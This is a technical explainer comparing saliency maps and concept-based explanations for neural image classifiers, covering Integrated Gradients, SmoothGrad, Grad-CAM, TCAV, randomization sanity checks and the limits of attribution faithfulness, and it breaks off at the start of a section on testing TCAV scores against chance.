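# Concept-based explanations of neural networks compared with saliency maps

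## What a saliency map and a concept explanation each tell you

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, horse or shovel. Training sets the network's millions of numerical weights, but nobody can tell from reading them why one photograph scored high for "zebra". Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to find the reason. One of its oldest tools for images is the saliency map, a picture that scores each part of one input by its importance to one prediction. A more recent tool is the concept-based explanation, which states how much a property that a person could recognise, such as "striped", affects the network's output. Both also exist for text, with words in place of pixels. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that computes both for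 language models.

### A network in two steps

A classifier might give "zebra" its highest score for a photograph of a zebra on grassland. The computation behind that score is easier to explain if it is split in two, as *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) does by writing the model as f(x) = g(h(x)). The inner function h turns the photograph x into activations, the numbers that one layer of the network produces, treated as a single vector. The outer function g turns the activations into logits, the raw scores for the classes.

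A concept explanation can use the activations of any layer, and the choice of layer affects how accurately a concept can be detected. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers to detect various concepts from the activations of different layers. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while accuracy on objects and people rose towards the later layers.

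A final operation, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that sum to one. Explanation methods often explain a logit instead of a probability. The probability of "zebra" can go up merely because the logit for "horse" goes down, so an explanation of the probability may be partly about horses. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which introduced their saliency maps for deep image classifiers.

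Most of the methods rest on the gradient. Suppose for a moment that the zebra logit were a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. The weight on each pixel would then show directly how strongly the logit responds to it. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Here S is the zebra logit, and w is its gradient, with one entry for each pixel and colour channel. If an entry is 0.5, raising the corresponding pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005.

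A gradient describes the effect of small changes around one input, and it can mislead about large ones. Once the network's response to stripes has levelled off, adding or removing a little stripe barely changes the logit, so the gradient is close to zero, even if painting the zebra brown would greatly lower the logit. The gradient can also be taken with respect to activations in the middle of the network, which gives the logit's response to a small change in each activation. The simplest saliency maps use pixel gradients, and many concept explanations use activation gradients.

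### One photograph, two outputs

To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient in a single backward pass through the network, dropped the signs, kept the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the results as an image. Suppose the map for the zebra photograph is bright along the animal's flank and dark over the grass. This gives a location but doesn't show whether the logit depends on the stripes, the contrast of black and white, or the outline of a horse-like body, since all of these occupy the same pixels.

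*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bird photograph that a network correctly classified as a Northern Flicker. A heatmap of the prediction was strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap alone did not show whether colour or shape was decisive, or how the head compared with the plumage. When the researchers split the same prediction into contributions from separate channels of a hidden layer, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, whereas a reader of the heatmap would probably have named the eye.

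A concept explanation starts from a property, such as "striped". Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1. For "striped", a zebra's flank would score near 1, a plain brown horse near 0, and an okapi, which has stripes only on its legs and rump, somewhere between. The next step is to find something inside the network that corresponds to the property, commonly a direction in the activations that separates striped things from other things. One can then compute whether moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the zebra logit. TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, repeats this computation for every zebra image in a collection and reports the share of images for which the logit rises. The resulting explanation is a statement such as "stripes raise the zebra logit for most zebra images".

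A TCAV score doesn't show where a concept appears in an image or how much it contributes to the prediction. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, point out that "grass" and "dimples" could get identical TCAV scores for the class "golf ball" even though one contributes far more, because the score counts only the direction of each effect.

The literature has no settled definition of a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) instead gives three requirements: an example of the concept should mean something on its own, examples should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear". It seems better to leave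 importance out of the definition, as Kůr and colleagues do. "Striped" is a concept whether or not a given network uses it, and if importance were part of the definition, it would make no sense to ask whether a concept matters.

### Scope and unit

The heatmap and the sentence about stripes differ in both scope and unit. Scope is the range of inputs an explanation covers. A local explanation holds for one input, while a global explanation holds across the inputs of a class. The unit is what the explanation assigns importance to, either pixels or concepts. Scope and unit vary independently, and all four combinations exist, but papers often treat the two as a single distinction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the field as running from pixel-level saliency to global concept-based techniques.

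| | Pixels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **One prediction** | A heatmap over this photograph, brightest on the zebra's flank | "In this photograph, stripes contribute more to the zebra logit than grass does" |
| **A whole class** | An image generated from scratch to make the zebra logit as high as possible | "Stripes raise the zebra logit for most zebra images" |

Concepts can explain single predictions, and this is often where they are most useful. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) examined a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network had classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlighted regions of the picture but did not explain the mistake. Their concept method identified two main influences and located each in the image. One was "dirt", and the other was something the researchers labelled "ski pants". They suggest that the network had seen such trousers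 in training pictures of people shovelling snow. The method does not establish this interpretation, but it could be tested on other photographs.

Pixels can also explain a whole class, though they are less suited to it. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and gradually adjusted its pixels to raise the logit of one class, with a penalty on extreme values. The resulting images are not based on any particular photograph and show several aspects of the class at once. *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu, 2021) instead averaged many heatmaps from a network that detects eye diseases in wide-angle images of the retina, and found that the average maps agreed with medical knowledge. Averaging works there because, once the right eyes are flipped, each pixel position shows roughly the same part of the eye in every image. Zebras can appear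 anywhere in a photograph and face either way, so averaging their heatmaps would produce a blur.

A concept can be important to a class but contribute little to a particular prediction. Some models pass every prediction through a layer of concept values and compute each logit as a weighted sum of those values. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the weight in such a model as the concept's class-wide importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "striped" has a weight of 4 for the zebra class. In a photograph where "striped" has a value of 0.9, it adds 3.6 to the zebra logit. For a zebra caked in mud, the value may be only 0.1, so it adds 0.4. Stripes matter a great deal for this model's zebra class, but saying so would poorly explain its output for the muddy zebra. The value alone is also a poor guide, because "grass" may be present everywhere in a picture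 and still add nothing to the logit if its weight is zero.

A "class-wide" explanation can cover only part of a class. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales (2026) explains collections of images that share a behaviour the user chooses, such as all the zebra photographs that a network mistakes for horses.

### Where the concepts come from

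Anyone who chooses concepts as the unit of explanation has a third choice to make about where the concepts come from. People can name the concepts in advance and supply examples of each, or an algorithm can learn them from the network's activations and people can interpret them afterwards.

With named concepts, the user chooses a concept such as "striped", collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30), and gets an answer about stripes. The set of concepts available to an explanation is its concept list, and nothing outside the list can appear in the answer. If the network relies on savannah grass but nobody included grass in the list, the explanation won't show that.

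Learned concepts come without names. The algorithm finds a recurring pattern in the activations, and the researcher looks at the image patches where the pattern is strongest and decides that it stands for "black-and-white stripes" or "dry grass". This can reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as the astronaut's "ski pants". The name is still a human judgement, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "red spot" reflect their own subjective reading of example images. De Santis and colleagues also note that discovery methods often fail to extract concepts that are important for the task.

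Some automated methods do not learn their concepts from the classifier's activations. Elisha and colleagues use other AI models to propose descriptive phrases for each class and to find matching regions in photographs. No person labels anything, but the phrases are chosen before anyone looks inside the classifier, so they count as named concepts here.

### Faithful and convincing

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and these explanations are of little use without it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful saliency map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

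Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects what the network does, because people judge explanations against what they already believe. People know that zebras have stripes, so a map that highlights the stripes looks right to them. But stripes have many edges, so an edge detector would highlight them too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several saliency methods with a plain edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, and found that some of the methods produced strikingly similar output to the detector's. An image like this can clearly outline a zebra without carrying any information about the classifier.

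Concept explanations can have the same problem, and it may be harder to spot because they are expressed in words. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) imagine a classifier that depends only on whether an animal is black or white. In the example data, 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" may then lie close together in the activations, so a TCAV-style test can indicate that "cat" matters to the model even though it uses only colour.

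An explanation can improve people's decisions without describing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the stated reason itself. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads an explanation of a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual grounds.

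Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so an input on which it fails can always be found. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. This is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A claim that an explanation is faithful should therefore name the test used.

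### The order of work

An explanation should start from a question more specific than "why zebra?", such as "why a zebra and not a horse?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which helps explain why a picture shows a husky and not a shih-tzu but is irrelevant to why it shows a dog and not a cat. Similarly, the network may use stripes to distinguish a zebra from a horse, while legs and a head would be enough to distinguish it from a lorry.

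The user's question determines whether an explanation should cover one prediction or a whole class, and whether it should refer to image regions or concepts. A saliency map may be enough to answer "Is the classifier using the animal in this photograph or the photographer's caption?", because the question concerns one prediction and two separate regions. "Will it miss zebras whose stripes are hard to see?" is about a property of a whole class, so the user needs a concept explanation and must decide whether to name the concepts or learn them.

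The explanation itself comes only after this. The basic saliency map takes one backward pass. For concept explanations, De Santis and colleagues needed one or two minutes on a desktop computer to explain a single prediction across seven layers, and between five and thirty minutes to explain a class using 200 images. Learning a large set of concepts can take hours.

The check should come before the interpretation, because it is difficult to judge a heatmap or a list of concepts impartially after deciding what it means. The check should also be one that the explanation could fail. For the zebra photograph, one can cover the regions that the map marks as important and see whether the logit falls more than when one covers other regions of the same size.

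## How to make a saliency map and check that it reflects the model

The basic saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues scores pixel i of photograph x by the gradient of the class logit S:

M_i(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x_i.

When people tried this on photographs, the maps looked speckled and could miss features that mattered. Later variants gave sharper maps, but these looked nearly the same whichever class they were meant to explain. Each method below fixes one of these problems and leaves others, and some of the fixes made it harder to tell whether a map depends on the network at all.

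### Gradients that miss what matters

The levelling-off that can hide a zebra's stripes from the gradient is easy to see in a network with a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Because of this flattening, usually called saturation, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though moving x back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

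An early modification multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value:

x_i × ∂S(x)/∂x_i.

If the logit were a weighted sum of pixels, this product would be exactly what pixel i adds to it. For a deep network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The product gives simpler and sharper maps, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. Pixels with a value of 0 always get a score of 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background would leave out the ball. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation, because the product is still 0 wherever the gradient is 0.

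Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does cure it. The user first chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For photographs this is usually a black image. The next step is to generate a series of images between the baseline and the photograph, which for a black baseline are simply darker copies of the photograph, and to compute the gradient at each one. The attribution of pixel i is its average gradient along this path, multiplied by the difference between its value in the photograph and its value in the baseline:

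A_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

This equals f(2) − f(0) because Integrated Gradients has the property of attribution completeness, which means that the attributions always add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline. Users can check the computation against this total, since a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite sum. Five even steps in the example, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, give an attribution of 0.8, which is 20% too low. Twenty-five steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were generally enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. A correct total confirms only the arithmetic, because attributions can add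 up correctly even when they are assigned to the wrong pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal of its own. The score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and attributions relative to that image would partly describe the altered microscope. A black image avoids this problem, but the formula gives an attribution of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline. The pure black stripes of a zebra would therefore get no credit, however much the network relied on them.

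Other paths from the baseline to the photograph would also produce attributions with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line with a theorem that only this path always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that each of four sets of axioms uniquely identifies the method within a class of methods.

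Proofs like these don't determine which attribution a user should want. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path. Shapley values, an alternative from game theory, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline to their actual values, so each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective.

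### Noise, resolution and class

The speckle has a different origin. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by a distance too small for a person to notice and plotted the gradient for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, yet the gradient fluctuated sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the fluctuations away. One adds random noise to the photograph, computes the map, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

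(1/n) × Σ M(x + ε_k), for k = 1 to n,

where each ε_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The maps looked best with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and improved little after 50 samples. The same averaging works on top of other methods, including Integrated Gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by how they looked, since nobody knew what the correct maps were. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later showed that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and add noise of their own. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the example at x = 2, a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if it falls below 1.

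How a map is displayed also affects what people see in it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by dropping the signs of the gradients. The gradients for a ball, for example, change sign depending on whether the ball is darker or brighter than its background, even though it is a ball either way. Dropping the signs also mattered a great deal in later tests of the methods.

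Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, dealt with the resemblance between maps for different classes. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the detailed pixel maps of the time were almost identical for "cat" and "dog". Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records where each one responds, which yields one grid of activations per filter, called a feature map. The method has three steps:

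1. Compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to every entry of each feature map A^k, and average over the Z positions in the grid to get one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂A^k_ij.
2. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ α_k A^k).
3. Stretch the result to the size of the photograph.

An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), produced similar maps but required a particular structure at the end of the network. Other networks had to be altered and retrained, which raised the classification error by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks without altering or retraining them, but its maps are coarse. For VGG-16, a standard classifier, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so it may highlight a zebra's flank but not its individual stripes.

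To get the detail back, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by one from Guided Backpropagation and named the product Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The resulting pictures are crisp, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a method that discards negative values cannot identify evidence against a class.

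### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and showed that a good-looking map proves little. They also proposed two tests of whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the learned weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random values. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map and measured its similarity to the original. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

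In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. A map that explains the learned relation between images and labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers reset. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

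Part of the reason is that a network's architecture can pick out edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one small convolutional filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the filter is random.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of resetting. The maps also still scored as similar to the originals on measures that ignored signs. But the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

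The discrepancy arises because the gradients are multiplied by the input. Random weights scramble the gradients and their signs, but the pixel values stay the same. The product is zero where the photograph is black and tends to be large, whether positive or negative, where it is bright. Without the signs, the map looks like a speckled copy of the photograph. Checking whether the map shows the bird therefore can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

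### How much a pass or a failure proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task may have caused some of the failures. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else for a network to respond to, so a correct map should highlight the digit for a trained network and might also do so for a random one. Similar maps for the two networks would then not be evidence for or against the method.

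They therefore built tasks on which trained and untrained networks should differ. In one task, each image contained two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. Plain gradients did the same.

This refutes the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. The method is still unsafe for an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, because its map may look the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass a carefully designed test, the test is too weak to choose between them. Tasks with a known answer are more demanding, and Kim and colleagues built one by printing captions on photographs.

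Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that two ways of testing saliency maps give contradictory results. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it does worst when researchers reset the model's weights.

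They trace the conflict partly to noise. The tests commonly compare maps by structural similarity, which depends on how the pixel values of two images vary together. Random noise is uncorrelated with other images, so a map of pure noise does very well on the tests even though it explains nothing. Plain gradients are noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

The other part of the explanation is that resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the reset. Large activations also tend to keep their influence, which Binder and colleagues prove for a single neuron. If two groups contain the same number of activations, and those in one are at least ten times as large as those in the other, the chance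 under random weights that the small group outweighs a positive contribution from the large one is at most about 3%.

Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNet-34, preserve even more because these connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset a layer of ResNet-34, its logits remained correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

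Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They think the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank two methods that both respond. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. Their own blurring test isn't decisive either because, as they acknowledge, it produces partly implausible images, and a different way of altering the image would give different numbers.

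The result can also depend on the network, so a pass on one network is weak evidence about how the method will do on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested networks that find and label several objects in one picture, and concluded that the network mattered more than the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation did well on the detector EfficientDet-D0, but that network has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On another detector, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced checkerboard patterns in the maps, which raised the similarity scores.

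Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still run the tests, mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes the weight reset among its measures of fidelity and describes a newer variant that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the results more stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the reset only as a complementary diagnostic. It found that resetting the last three feed-forward layers left the maps from one method, SplitLRP, almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1. Given those objections, this result is a reason to investigate SplitLRP further but does not justify discarding it.

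*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a model of the Earth's atmosphere, found that Integrated Gradients did fairly well for a forecast of Hurricane Laura, despite its earlier poor reputation. The paper also improves the test itself. It compares the trained model's map with maps from five sets of random weights, and it compares each map with the input. The second comparison directly measures how much a map copies the input, which is what made Integrated Gradients so misleading in 2018.

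*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports its test well. It resets every parameter and repeats the whole procedure on 100 photographs. The correlation between the old and new maps is 0.278, and the regions they select overlap by about 4%. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also resets the weights, but adds a weaker test that shuffles the image's pixels and checks that the map changes. An edge detector would pass the shuffling test, because its output changes with the image.

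### When a positive attribution points the wrong way

A map can pass all these tests and still mislead someone who uses it to predict what happens when an input changes. Suppose another function of one input has f(x) = 3x up to x = 1 and f(x) = 4 − x beyond it. The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. The gradient is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so its average is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 2 × 1 = +2. Yet raising x from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output to 1.9.

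The attribution correctly accounts for the difference in output between x = 2 and x = 0, but it has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to know whether raising x would increase the output. The function g(x) = x also has an attribution of +2 at x = 2, but its output increases with x. The two functions can't be told apart from the attribution alone.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for all methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the property described above, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over that distribution. Linearity, as they define it, concerns models whose features do not interact. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j must get the same attribution it would get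 from f_j alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Inputs.** The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. A black image is normally far enough away.
- **Models.** The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and for them the common methods work correctly.

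Now suppose that a user must decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Treat "rises" as the default and "falls" as the finding. Specificity is the probability of keeping the default when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability of reporting a fall when it does fall. Bilodeau and colleagues define each as the lowest value over all models of the relevant kind, and prove that

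specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both specificity and sensitivity, while always answering "rises" scores 1 on specificity and 0 on sensitivity. Both strategies reach the limit without using the attribution. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no rule for reading attributions can guarantee a better result across every model in the set. The proof generalises the comparison of f and g by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, one can change the function between the baseline and the input to produce that value.

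Bilodeau and colleagues give two further results that bear on how often attributions mislead on the networks people train, which a worst case doesn't show. The first concerns simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

For the second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. But the image experiments treated single pixels as features, and people read heatmaps by region, so these results do not show whether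 a highlighted flank matters to the zebra logit.

Two approaches still work despite the theorem. One is to use the gradient, which is reliable for very small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can achieve perfect sensitivity and specificity for such changes. The other is to change the input and run the model again, as many times as needed to answer the question.

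They calculate the number of evaluations needed for a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. For a 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when the features vary by 5%, their formula gives about five evaluations for a single feature. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000. Questions about saliency maps are often narrower. Covering the zebra's flank with a grey patch and reading the new logit takes one evaluation, but the answer holds only for that patch.

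### A checking procedure

A practitioner who wants to rely on a saliency map can proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the output and the change of interest.** For "why a zebra and not a horse?", explain the zebra logit minus the horse logit.
2. **Choose the method to fit.** Use the plain gradient for very small changes, Integrated Gradients for a comparison with a baseline, and Grad-CAM for a rough location. With Integrated Gradients, confirm that the attributions add up to within 5%, and repeat the computation with a second baseline.
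3. **Reset the weights.** Do this for the network and the kind of images in question, with several sets of random weights. Compare the maps with and without signs, and compare each map with the photograph. Include a full reset, because single layers can give erratic results. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), resetting only the first layer brought the correlation between maps down to 0.11, while resetting only the fourth left it at 0.92. A map that hardly changes needs an explanation before anyone uses it, but a bigger change does not make a better map.
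4. **Edit the photograph.** Compare the effect of covering the marked regions with that of covering others of equal size, using at least two kinds of cover, such as grey and blur, because the score may fall merely because the edited image looks unlike anything in the training data. For a question about two classes, follow the gap between them, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* does while removing regions in steps of 10%.
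5. **Limit the claim to the edits.** "Blurring the flank lowers the zebra logit more than blurring the grass" is a claim that the test supports. Whether the map helps people make better decisions requires a separate study.

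## How to test whether a named concept matters to a class

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a concept, such as stripes, itself raises the zebra logit across zebra photographs in general. Covering a zebra's flank with a grey patch can show that the region matters in one photograph, but not that the stripes do. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for trained networks, and the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned.

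### From example pictures to a direction

The user first collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped shirts, striped wallpaper and striped fish, and a second set of random pictures. These examples are the only definition of "striped" that the method uses. They can come from any source. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used pictures from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture generated from the network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

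The user then chooses a layer, runs both sets of pictures through the network and records that layer's activations. For a convolutional layer, the user flattens each picture's feature maps into one vector, so 512 maps of 14 by 14 cells become a vector of 100,352 numbers.

Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the striped vectors from the random ones. It computes w·a + b for an activation vector a and classifies the picture as striped if the result is positive. The points where w·a + b = 0 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is w scaled to length 1.

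Subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the striped pictures gives a CAV more quickly than training a classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite an average speed-up of about 46 times, and found that this difference of means gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses this method to explain networks that predict where species live.

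Before using the CAV, one should check that the classifier works on pictures it has not seen. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) concentrated on CAVs whose classifiers reached at least 90% accuracy. High accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about stripes. The remaining steps of TCAV are meant to test whether the rest of the network uses that information.

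Sorting other pictures by how closely their activations line up with the CAV can also show that the direction stands for more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

### Scoring a class

The score rests on the gradient of the class logit S with respect to the activations a. For each photograph x of the class, the user multiplies this gradient by the CAV, v:

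s(x) = (∂S/∂a) · v.

This directional derivative s(x), also called the sensitivity, is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move very slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which s(x) is positive.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has five photographs.

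| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
| 5 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | No |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the first sensitivity were 0.001 instead of 1.0.

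The choice of layer can decide the result. If only a weighted sum lies between the layer and the logit, the gradient consists of the weights and is the same for every photograph. The directional derivative along a single CAV then has the same sign for every photograph, so the CAV's score must be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore exclude such layers.

They also found that different layers can give contradictory scores. In a network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although the classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both. Complete disagreement, with half the layers on each side, was rare, occurring for 5.5% of the concept-class pairs in that network and 2.1% of those they tried in an ImageNet network. They advise computing CAVs at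 several layers, and a result that appears at only one deserves some suspicion.

### Testing the score against chance

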